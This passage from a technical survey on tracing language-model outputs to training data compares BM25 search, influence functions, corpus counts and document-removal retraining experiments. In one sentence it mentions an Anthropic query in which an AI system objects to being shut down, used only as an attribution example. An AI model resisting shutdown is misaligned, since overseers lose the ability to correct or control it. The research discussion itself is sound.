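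TracIn's F1 of 0.02 is much worse than its results on Akyürek and colleagues' shortlists would suggest. Chen and colleagues found that TracIn tends to return examples with the same hidden word as the query. For a question about the Comptroller of Maryland, its second result was a list of states in which something "is found", with "Maryland" as the missing word. They didn't run TracIn on VitaminC, where an influence method might have had an advantage over BM25. A page saying David was born in Lyon would tend to make "Paris" less probable, and an influence function can give it a negative score.

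The ranking of the methods thus depends heavily on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 beats gradient methods in some studies, including Akyürek and colleagues' and Chang and colleagues', and loses to them in others. Yu and colleagues' own benchmark uses fictitious facts, some tied to tokens added to the model's vocabulary, so that only the documents stating a fact can have taught it. This makes the answer key a much better guide to influence, as it does with Akyürek and colleagues' synthetic facts. But it also removes the redundancy and the half-known facts that make real corpora difficult.

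Chen and colleagues say fact tracing aims to find the training examples that are the "knowledge source" of a model's answer. FASTTRACK is better than BM25 at finding texts that support a claim. But like BM25, it doesn't use the model that gave the answer, so its results can't show that the model learned from those texts.

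## How far do search and influence agree on ordinary model outputs?

Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with influence estimates on 100 prompts, including "She felt a surge of excitement when" and "A talking parrot sat on the shoulder of". Researchers can list the documents that state David's birthplace, but they can't list the correct documents for a continuation of these prompts. Anders and colleagues couldn't score either method for correctness, so they measured how far the two rankings agree.

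Anders and colleagues had Google's Gemini write the prompts, and checked by hand that these varied in topic and ambiguity. Six small models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma3-1B and two sizes of GPT-2) continued each prompt by up to 300 tokens. The prompt and continuation together formed the query. For each query, the researchers ranked the same 100,000 web documents, each cut to 300 tokens, once by BM25 and once by an EK-FAC estimate of influence on the model's loss.

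### Agreement at depth d

The agreement at depth d is the number of documents that appear in the top d of both rankings, divided by d. Suppose BM25 ranks five documents in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the influence function ranks them A, D, B, E, C.

| Depth d | BM25's top d | Influence's top d | Shared pages | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A, B | A, D | 1 | 0.50 |
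| 3 | A, B, C | A, D, B | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, D, B, E | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | all | all | 5 | 1.00 |

Both rankings contain the same pages, so agreement always reaches 1 at full depth, and the shallow depths are the informative ones. Anders and colleagues chose this measure over an ordinary rank correlation, which would depend mostly on the order of the many documents unrelated to the query.

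The two depths can also differ. BM25's top two pages, A and B, are both in influence's top three. Of influence's top two, A and D, only A is in BM25's top three. The results for OLMo2-1B are lopsided in the same direction:

| Depth d in the other ranking | BM25's top 100 found in influence's top d | Influence's top 100 found in BM25's top d | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
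| 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| 20,000 | about 80% | about 65% | 20% |

The two lists of 100 share eleven documents, about 110 times as many as two unrelated rankings would, but the other 89 in each list are different. The columns must match in the first row because both count the same shared documents. The difference between them was statistically significant at almost all greater depths. The other five models gave similar results, except that for Gemma3-1B the gap closed beyond a depth of about 5,000.

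Anders and colleagues describe influence as more "predictive" of BM25 than BM25 is of influence. In other words, influence's top 100 contains more documents that the other method ranks very low. Some of these may have influenced the answer while sharing few words with it, and others may be errors. Unlike TrackStar, the influence formula in this study doesn't scale each document's gradient to unit length. Cutting every document to 300 tokens removes most of the effect of document length, but a garbled page can still have a large gradient and score highly for many unrelated prompts.

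Agreement also varies widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. The two methods' top three documents match closely for "Renewable energy sources include" but don't resemble each other at all for "If you look closely, you will notice". This may be because "renewable" is a rare word that leads BM25 to the right subject, while the words of the second prompt could occur on a page about anything. The prompts were not balanced by subject, though, so the experiment can't show which kinds of output a word search is good enough for.

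### The locked door

For the prompt "To open the locked door, you'll need", Anders and colleagues found the top three documents from both BM25 and the influence estimate highly relevant, except BM25's third. That document was about Scrum, a method for organising software projects, and the influence estimate ranked it 9,772nd. The query includes the model's continuation, so BM25 can match documents on words that have little to do with doors.

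Influence ranks the Scrum document 9,772nd out of 100,000, which is still in the top tenth. A document picked at random would come about 50,000th on average. The drop in rank looks like a success for influence, and people using a search tool would welcome it, but nobody trained the model without the document to see whether its answer changed.

The study ranks influence by the absolute size of the score, so a document with a score of −6 ranks above one with +5. The top 100 can therefore mix documents that made the continuation more probable with documents that made it less probable. If the model wrote "a key", a page saying that you need a key to open a locked door would probably have a positive score, and a page recommending a crowbar might have a negative one. Both pages share words with the query, so both could count towards the agreement with BM25, even though the second made the answer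 less probable.

The absolute score is reasonable for finding documents that affected the output in either direction, but finding where the model learned to write "a key" requires the sign. Grosse and colleagues looked only at documents with positive influence, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) keeps the signs when ranking candidates for OLMo 2. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, point out that signed scores are also easier to compare with text similarity, because training on a similar text is more likely to lower the loss on the query than to raise it.

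### What a word filter leaves out

Influence studies often use word overlap to decide which documents to score, so when the two rankings disagree, the studies may leave out documents that influence would rank highly. EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 V100 processors, even with only 100,000 documents. Anders and colleagues project that 1,000 prompts and a billion documents would take about 20 days on 1,024 of the faster H200 processors. But scaling up their measured hour linearly, with their own conversion between the two processors, gives about 2,000 days, unless many prompts share the work of computing each document's gradient.

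Grosse and colleagues note that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. When they used their TF-IDF filter, they therefore scored only the 10,000 sequences with the most word overlap with the query, and they warn that this significantly biases the results. If two queries return different influential sequences, the model may have drawn on different texts, or the filter may have matched different words. The filter also hides cases where the model generalises between more abstractly related texts, which they consider some of the most interesting.

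For OLMo2-1B, keeping only BM25's top 1,000 of 100,000 documents before influence scoring would remove 72 of the 100 documents with the highest influence scores. Keeping the top 20,000 would still remove about 35.

Anders and colleagues also tested filtering directly. For each query, they took one method's top 100 documents and 100 random ones, and checked how well the other method's scores told the two groups apart. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a document picked at random from the top group scores higher than one picked at random from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three top documents score 9, 6 and 2, and two random ones score 5 and 1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83.

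That is the value they found when they used influence to score BM25's top documents. When they used BM25 to score influence's top documents, the AUC was only 0.63.

BM25's reported AUC of 0.63 may be somewhat too low. Anders and colleagues pooled the documents from all 100 queries to draw the curve, and BM25 scores tend to grow with the number of words in the query. A random document for a long query can therefore score higher than a good match for a short one. The ranks in the table above avoid this problem because they compare documents only within a query. Joining the table's points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.83 for influence, which matches the reported value, and about 0.75 for BM25. Even at 0.75, a BM25 filter that keeps only a small fraction of the corpus would lose most of the documents that influence ranks highest.

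Anders and colleagues nevertheless suggest a hybrid, in which BM25 finds candidates and influence ranks them. They take the 0.83 as a sign that this works, and it does suggest that influence can usefully reorder BM25's results, for example by moving the Scrum document down. But influence can't add a document that BM25 has left out, and the lower figure measures this risk.

Schoenegger and Roth advise using a low-compute filter only with a more compute-intensive attribution method of the same kind. They compared 12 attribution methods on seven models, including OLMo 2 1B, after fine-tuning each on five datasets. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Between methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one compared words and the other compared embeddings, and never when one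 matched words and the other used gradients.

Their results don't contradict the 11% overlap. They scored only 1,000 random documents per model and dataset, so most pairs probably consisted of two documents with little bearing on the query. Two methods can disagree about those documents while agreeing on the few that matter. Their word-based methods also differed from ordinary search, because they treated two documents as similar if both resembled the same other documents in the training data. Their advice is hard to follow for a whole corpus, because a gradient-based filter needs a gradient for every document, a computation that a word filter avoids.

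Two findings suggest what a word filter might miss. Schoenegger and Roth found that gradients and embeddings often grouped examples in which a model refuses an unsafe request with examples in which it states its knowledge cutoff date, though the two kinds of text share neither topic nor meaning. Anthropic took the ten English training sequences that most influenced an English query in which an AI system objects to being shut down, then measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. This influence grew considerably with model size. An English page shares almost no words with a Korean query, so BM25 would have discarded these sequences. The trend with size also suggests that experiments on models of one or two billion parameters may understate how much a word filter misses in larger ones.

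Some older evidence points the other way. For text classifiers, *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) reports that no influence method could find influential training examples that shared no words with the test example unless the word embeddings were kept fixed during training. A word filter would lose little in that setting. But sorting comments by toxicity is a much narrower task than continuing any prompt, and the result could also mean that the methods missed influence that was present.

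### Where the 100,000 documents came from

Anders and colleagues drew their documents at random from DCLM, a large collection of web text. This is a sensible choice for OLMo2-1B if the sample came from DCLM-Baseline, which supplies 2.95 billion of the 3.08 billion documents in the OLMo 2 pretraining mix, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* reports 4 trillion training tokens, about one pass through that mix, so the model probably trained on nearly all of such a sample. But DCLM is also the name of the wider project, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes DCLM-Baseline as only the top tenth, by quality, of a larger filtered collection. A sample from that larger collection would consist mostly of text that the model never trained on.

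The sample contains about one document for every 30,000 in the mix. If 300 pages in the corpus gave David's birthplace, there would be about a 1% chance that the sample included any of them. For most prompts, the documents that most influenced the answer are almost certainly missing, so both methods are ranking whatever loosely related pages the sample happens to contain. The top 100 is also a broad group, making up 0.1% of the sample, which is equivalent to three million documents in the full mix. Agreement among the top 100 results from the whole corpus could be higher or lower than 11%.

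The checkpoint labeled OLMo2-1B in the study is the Instruct version, which also went through midtraining and post-training after pretraining. Some of its habitual phrasing may come from those later stages, and a sample of web pages contains none of the post-training conversations.

The makers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma keep their training data private, so outsiders can't confirm that any of the 100,000 documents was used to train these models. An influence function still returns a score for a document the model never trained on, but the score then estimates the effect of adding it to the training data. The rankings agreed to a similar extent for all six models, which suggests that the agreement doesn't depend on whether the documents were training data. The agreement therefore can't show that a model learned anything from them.

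It is also unclear how far the study's results apply to OLMoTrace, which selects documents by exact matches and uses BM25 only to rank them. Exact matching is a stricter filter than BM25, because a document that uses the same words in a different order may never become a candidate. Anders and colleagues leave comparisons with infini-gram and embeddings to future work.

### Why better estimators agree more

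The study's most encouraging result is that agreement with BM25 rose as the influence estimates became more sophisticated. At depth 100, agreement was about 1% with plain gradients. It was higher with a diagonal approximation of the Hessian, which corrects each direction separately, and reached 11% with full EK-FAC. We would expect this pattern if BM25 partly tracks real influence and the better estimators contain less noise.

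But agreement could also rise for a reason unrelated to accuracy. BM25 gives little weight to common words, and the inverse Hessian similarly shrinks the directions on which many documents depend, so adding it may bring the two rankings closer simply because both now discount what is common. Both methods may also be sensitive to surface form. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) reports that small changes in wording or formatting can produce very different gradient scores even when the content is unchanged. If a document ranks highly in both lists because its phrasing resembles the query, the second list adds little evidence that the model learned from it.

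Agreement with BM25 cannot measure quality, since BM25 itself would get a perfect score. Testing the estimators requires documents whose effect is known independently. The benchmark of invented facts by Yu and colleagues comes closer to this. When the model had to learn the fixed outputs of invented functions, EK-FAC did better than plain gradients, which is separate evidence that the curvature correction helps. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, only about 45% of them were in its top fifty, and adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries made its results worse. BM25 did well throughout because the invented function names were easy to match.

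## What do word and fact counts in the corpus show about where an answer comes from?

Corpus counts allow a check that involves no ranking. Researchers sort test questions by how often the relevant words or facts occur in the training data, then see whether the model does better on the common ones. The argument is that if it does, it is probably relying on associations stored from particular texts, because a model that had learned a general rule should do about as well on rare cases as on common ones.

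This argument works better for arithmetic than for birthplaces. A model could learn a rule for multiplication, but no rule gives David's birthplace, so a model that answers "Paris" either learned the fact from text or guessed well. If accuracy on facts did not rise with frequency, the most likely explanations would be good guessing or a count that leaves out most of the relevant text.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

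Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tried the argument on arithmetic. They tested GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile. They counted the whole numbers in the Pile and asked the models to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. The prompt usually contained a few solved examples. Their measure is the performance gap:

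performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

| GPT-J's task | Solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first number | Gap by how often the first number occurs near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 82.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
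| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points | 31.0 points |

The accuracy gaps between common and rarer numbers are large for multiplication, although even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23.

The gap disappeared in only one task, converting decades to years. With two solved examples, GPT-J got 76.5% right and the gap was 38.8 points. With eight, it got 99.6% right and the gap was zero. Razeghi and colleagues think the model could generalise because the task only requires adding a zero. They may be right, but any gap must be small when accuracy is nearly perfect. At 99.6%, it could be at most 4 points, even if every error fell in the rarest tenth.

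Frequent numbers also tend to be easier. People write 20 more often than 23, and 20 × 7 is easier to work out than 23 × 7, so a model that had learned a multiplication procedure but sometimes made mistakes would do better on common numbers too. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that confounders may remain. But they suggest that a model may need to show no accuracy gap between common and rare numbers before we can say it reasons. This seems too strict, since a schoolchild who knows long multiplication will also make more mistakes with 23 than with 20.

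### Facts that many documents mention

In the classic study of fact counts, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues ran an entity linker over several pretraining corpora. An entity linker recognises names in a text and connects each to a database entry, so that different names for Dante count as the same person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

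On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM got 25% right when about ten documents mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* finds a similar relation in OLMo during training.

 The relation held at six checkpoints, and the 2025 paper describes it as linear when frequency is on a logarithmic scale.

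To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how people did on Natural Questions, a set of questions that come with Wikipedia text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so were models given the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt. The rare questions were therefore not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on C4 and one on a reduced C4. To make the reduced version, they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions. This removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as well on questions that originally had few.

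This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data themselves. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but separating the effect of the removal from the effect of shorter training would take a comparison with questions whose documents were still there. The small drop for rare facts also doesn't show that the few documents about them had no influence, because the first model did poorly on those facts and had little accuracy to lose.

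### A model that always answers "English"

A rising curve can appear even if a model has no information about the people in the questions. Suppose we ask for the native languages of 800 people, and the model answers "English" every time. The counts below are invented.

| Pages that mention both the person and the language | Facts | Facts whose answer is "English" | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
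| 1–10 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 11–100 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 101–1,000 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| more than 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Accuracy rises from 10% to 80% even though the model has only a prior that favors English. It rises because English speakers have more pages in an English corpus, and because "English" is a common word that appears on pages about all sorts of people. The rise is therefore not good evidence that the model learned each person's language from pages about that person.

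When the facts are split by answer, accuracy is 100% in every row for people whose language is English and 0% in every row for everyone else. If the model had learned about individuals, accuracy would also rise with frequency among speakers of other languages.

Guessing one default answer can't explain most of Kandpal and colleagues' curve, because trivia questions have far too many different answers. Narrower defaults, such as "Paris" for French artists, could still contribute. The danger is greatest in datasets built from a single relation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) dropped the relation between landmarks and continents from their study, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, because 74% of the answers were "Antarctica".

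### What the count includes

A co-occurrence count is only a stand-in for the number of documents that state a fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen document, from those counted as relevant, for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents had enough information to answer the question, another 27% had something useful, and 40% had nothing relevant. If 300 pages mention David and Paris, perhaps 100 would let a reader work out where he was born. The share may well be lower for a man who lived and worked in Paris, since most pages would connect him with the city for other reasons.

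Counts can also be too low, because exact search misses other names and spellings, such as "Bootes" for the constellation "Boötes". *LMEnt* (2025) instead counts annotated mentions of entities, which it describes as more accurate than string matching. But counting every mention doesn't necessarily give the best measure of what a model could learn. The study's one-billion-parameter model was more accurate when a fact's two entities occurred together under their explicit names. A model may learn less about a person's birthplace from a page with "he was born there" than from one that names both the person and the place.

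Duplicates cause a different error, because they put a fact from one much-copied page in the same frequency band as a fact that many writers have stated in their own words. Models probably learn a fact better from varied wording. If so, the accuracy for that band averages over facts that models learn to different degrees.

Popularity is the hardest confound to remove. Famous people have more pages, translations, quiz questions and indirect clues, all of which may help a model. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether the frequency of one entity alone could explain their results. It predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities occurred together in fewer than five documents, so fame alone doesn't explain success on the rarest facts. The check doesn't cover common facts, where most of the rise in accuracy occurs.

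They also found that TriviaQA questions with more relevant documents in the Pile tend to have more in C4, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Counts from C4 would therefore predict the accuracy of a model trained on the Pile almost as well as counts from the Pile itself. So a rise in accuracy with document count doesn't show that the model learned its facts from the corpus used for the counts.

### Frequency and how a model stores a relation

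Merullo and colleagues looked inside the models. They asked whether a single linear function could turn the model's internal representation of any country into its representation of that country's capital, and likewise for 23 other relations. In symbols, the function is

representation of the answer ≈ W × representation of the subject + b

with the same W and b for every pair in the relation. To test it, they used the function to edit the representation of a subject. For example, they changed the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would say he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The score is the share of such edits that work.

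Merullo and colleagues were also more careful than most, reconstructing OLMo's training batches and counting pairs within each fixed-length sequence. These sequences often split a document, so two names at opposite ends of a long page may never appear in the same one. They found that counts over whole documents were slightly too high.

The score correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers occurred together, and less strongly with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) alone. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, relations whose subject-answer pairs occurred together more than about 1,000 times on average nearly always scored above 0.9. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already scored highly at that point.

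The relations that appeared most often in the training data were the ones the models represented most uniformly, which complicates the simple argument from frequency. A curve that rises with frequency therefore doesn't mean that the model stores each fact as an isolated association. The model must still have learned the facts from text, because the linear function can only produce "Paris" from "France" if the representation of France already carries that information.

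The models matched products to companies and stars to constellations far more accurately than the scores for the linear function would suggest. The pairs in both relations were rare. Given five solved examples, OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the average star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times in the corpus. The linear function worked for only 44% of the edits. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. It may have learned them from very few documents, or the counts may have missed alternative spellings such as "Bootes". Some star names also contain a form of the constellation's name, as Alpha Centauri does for Centaurus. When a correct answer has a low count, both therefore need a closer look before anyone concludes that the model reached the answer without textual support.

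Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate counts from the model itself, for cases where its corpus is unavailable. They fitted a predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an answer occurs were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. For "Princess Diana", which occurs 27,094 times, the predictor gave 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Estimates for subject-answer pairs, which matter more for tracing facts, were better than guessing the average on GPT-J (76% against 57%), but about the same when the predictor was fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo (68% against 67%).

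### Raw counts and conditional probabilities

A raw count leaves out the competing answers. Suppose 1,000 pages mention David, of which 300 also mention Paris and 250 mention Brussels, while only six pages mention an obscure engraver, and five of those also mention Lyon. David and Paris have the higher raw count, 300 to 5, but Lyon appears on a larger share of the engraver's pages (0.83) than Paris does on David's (0.30). That share is the conditional probability of the city given the person, and it measures how clearly the text favors one answer, while the raw count measures how many chances the model had to learn it.

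Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared models with the conditional probabilities in their own training data. For any string of tokens in the corpus, the empirical next-token distribution is

P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

If "was born in the city of" occurred 10,000 times in the corpus and "Paris" followed it 1,500 times, "Paris" would get a probability of 0.15. An infinitely flexible model that fitted its training data perfectly would make exactly these predictions. Izzo computed them from the Pile with infini-gram and compared them with those of Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

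He measured the difference by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the corpus continues a phrase with "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%, and the model gives 50% to "Paris", 30% to "Lyon" and 20% to "Rome", the distance is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

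For 20% of the contexts, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost a perfect match. Izzo chose his 83,963 contexts to cover a wide range of frequencies and lengths, from 1 to 64 tokens. In a random sample of training text, nearly all contexts would be long and would occur only once, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of what a model writes simply repeats corpus statistics.

The close matches were mostly boilerplate, and many were pieces of templates, markup or code. Among the tenth of contexts that the largest model matched best, the median context was 32 tokens long and occurred about 22,000 times, almost always with the same continuation. In the worst-matched tenth, the median context occurred twice. One of them, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurs once in the Pile, so the word that follows it has a probability of 1 in the corpus. The model reasonably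 spread its prediction over many words.

High counts didn't guarantee a match either. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model's predictions were further from the corpus when the continuations were more varied (rank correlation 0.81). Randomness in training explains only part of the mismatch. When Izzo compared models trained with different random seeds, the larger ones differed less from each other than from the corpus. He also warns that the two largest Pythia models started from incorrect settings, which may have made them worse.

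A match with the corpus statistics doesn't prove that the model learned from the matching passages. The model predicted fairly well what came after some contexts that occurred only a few times, such as program error reports and numbered lists. Izzo suggests that it had learned these continuations from similar text elsewhere. The method also gives no result for a prompt that never occurs in the corpus, because the formula would divide by a count of zero. Many questions about David would have this problem.

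### Entities that occur only once

If frequency matters so much, entities that a model saw only once should be a hard test. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 models with multiple-choice questions that another language model had written from passages of the training data. They counted exact string matches for each entity in the pretraining mix, then compared the most frequent entities with an equal number that occurred exactly once.

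The last column below gives results for questions about current events after the models' release. With four options, guessing would get 25%.

| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities that occur once | Events after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 47.5% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 52.6% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 60.5% |

The accuracy gap between frequent and rare entities is large and narrows somewhat in the biggest model. The models did only six to eight points better on rare entities than on events they can't have read about. This suggests that much of their accuracy on rare entities came from plausible guessing and general knowledge rather than from the single document that mentions them, though the comparison is rough because the questions came from different sources. Some rare entities may also occur many times under other names,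 and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that string matching can overlook paraphrased knowledge.

They suggest instead that the models fail on rare entities because they can't express facts they have stored. Their evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise correct answers from a model's internal activations. On entities that occur once, one probe of the seven-billion-parameter model scored 84%, while the model itself scored 54%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the probe learned to distinguish one right answer from one wrong answer, while the model had to choose among four.

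Another of their probes does choose among four options, and it got 75.7% right on the rare entities, which still leaves a 22-point gap in the probe's favour. However, the same kind of probe got 67.1% right on the events after the release, which the model can't have stored. Some of these questions could be answered from earlier knowledge, but the result makes it likely that the probes also use clues in the wording of the options. The hidden-knowledge explanation may be right for some facts, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

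The paper's claim that even the largest model stays below 50% on unseen content also depends on its choice of questions. The main results include only unseen questions that all three models had repeatedly failed to answer in open form. This helps exclude questions the models could already answer, but it also favors questions they are likely to get wrong. On the full set of current-events questions, the largest model scored 60.5%.

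In mathematics, exposure made much less difference. The seven-billion-parameter model solved 80.2% of the training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and 74.3% of the test problems, which were not in its training data. The largest model solved 90.1% and 87.6%, respectively. These results are close to what the frequency argument predicts for a general skill, although a new problem may still closely resemble many the model has seen.

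### Using counts to check an attribution method

Counts can help predict when supporting documents should matter. If a fact has a high count, its supporting pages are largely redundant, so a method is suspect if it gives one biography of David a huge score when a thousand others contain the same information. A correct answer is more informative when only three documents support it and it isn't also the default guess. The model has few other places to learn it, so a good attribution method should rank those three documents highly. If the answer is the default, such as "English" for a native language, a method that ranks other text higher may be right.

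TrackStar's results partly fit this prediction, since it retrieved a smaller share of supporting passages for the most common facts. The share was also low for rare facts, where the model may have been guessing from names. Anyone testing a method on rare facts should therefore first exclude answers that the model would also give for a similar but invented person.

Counts also provide a baseline for judging attribution methods. Suppose researchers delete the supporting documents for 200 facts, retrain the model and record which questions it no longer answers correctly. An attribution method can predict these failures by adding up the scores of the deleted documents. But Kandpal and colleagues' experiment suggests that the number of deleted documents predicts much of the result, and infini-gram can count them in milliseconds. If the attribution scores don't predict the failures better than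 the counts and the default answers do, the gradients have added nothing to this prediction.

A count can't show which documents an answer came from. If 300 pages mention both David and Paris, the count is 300 whether the model learned David's birthplace from one of them, all of them or none. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to score the pages individually or remove some of them and retrain the model.

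## Does removing the documents that search finds remove the knowledge?

If a model learned David's birthplace from the pages that mention both David and Paris, a model trained without those pages should get his birthplace wrong. Kandpal and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind by training a second model from scratch, which takes too much computation to repeat for every new question. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) use less computation by returning to a saved checkpoint, replacing some of the documents that came next, and repeating that part of the training.

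### Repeating a stretch of training

The method requires checkpoints from during training, the optimizer's state at each one, and the training documents in their original order. All of this is available for OLMo 2, so Nadkarni and colleagues used its models with one and seven billion parameters. They proceed like this:

1. Choose facts that the model had just learned. A fact qualifies if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, then right at this one and at all later ones up to a fixed point (step 10,000 for the smaller model and step 30,000 for the larger).
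2. Find the relevant documents in the stretch of training data just before that checkpoint.
3. Replace them with unrelated documents from the next stretch. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the original, so the amount of text stayed the same.
4. Restore the previous checkpoint and train over the edited stretch, with the same learning rate and everything else in the same order.
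5. Compare the result with a model that repeated the original stretch.

To promote learning, they do the reverse and move relevant documents from the next stretch into the current one.

The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", and the model had to pick the right answer from a list. Nadkarni and colleagues first replaced only documents that name both the subject and the answer, then all documents that name either. They trained each version five times because identical runs gave different results, which they attribute to noise from spreading the computation across many processors.

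| Model and training steps | Facts tested | Documents replaced (both names) | Documents replaced (either name) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, steps 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion parameters, steps 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, steps 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, steps 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy in all four cases. But the models still scored 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Only the much larger replacement brought them down to that baseline.

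Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents mentioning the entities cause the learning, including documents that don't mention both. The first replacement is good evidence that the documents with both names matter. The second is harder to interpret, partly because it replaced up to half of all the tokens. For David, it would also replace every page that mentions Paris. A model trained for 500 steps without the word might become less likely to answer "Paris" for anyone, so it could fail the question even if those pages contained nothing about David.

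Another test also suggests that documents about the specific pair matter. When the researchers replaced the matching documents with ones that express the same type of relation between different entities, accuracy fell about as much as with unrelated text. Statements about other capitals didn't make up for the loss of those about Greece and Athens.

The control was all the other ParaRel facts, and accuracy on these barely changed, so the edits did no general damage. However, the model had learned most of the control facts earlier or had yet to learn them, and facts it has only just learned may be easier to disrupt. A stricter control would use facts that the model learned in the same stretch of training and whose documents stayed in the training data.

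Adding documents also worked only partly. Accuracy rose well above the baseline but stayed below 100%, even though the original model learned all of these facts in the next stretch of training.

### Questions without two names to search for

Many exam questions don't ask about a pair of entities, so for three multiple-choice tests Nadkarni and colleagues ranked the documents with BM25 and with DPR, a neural retriever that compares texts by meaning. They replaced the top 1,000 documents for each question and trained each version three times.

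| Test and model | Original data | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU, 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |

The researchers chose only questions that the model had got right, so every figure in the column for the original data would be 100% if training were perfectly repeatable. When they repeated the same training, the model got 10% to 22% of the questions wrong. Park and colleagues' baseline of 100% did not account for these errors.

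Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the baseline of 25% to 28%. Replacing BM25's documents lowered accuracy more than replacing DPR's did. Nadkarni and colleagues link this to relevance, since GPT-5 rated more of BM25's documents as relevant to the question. But BM25's documents also contained 1.6 to 1.8 times as much text, so the difference may come partly from replacing more text.

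Adding BM25's documents had its largest effect on SciQ, where the larger model's accuracy on questions it had not yet learned rose from 12% to 59%. On OpenBookQA, the smaller model's accuracy rose only from 15% to 23%, which is still below the baseline, and DPR's documents didn't improve it.

Many of the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. GPT-5 rated the top 20 for each question (or a random 20 where the match was by names) and found that 10% to 61% had enough information to answer it, depending on the dataset and search method. Its agreement with a human annotator was only moderate. The lower-ranked documents among the 1,000 are probably even less relevant, so these experiments removed a lot of text unrelated to the answers. They may also have left in relevant text that the search missed.

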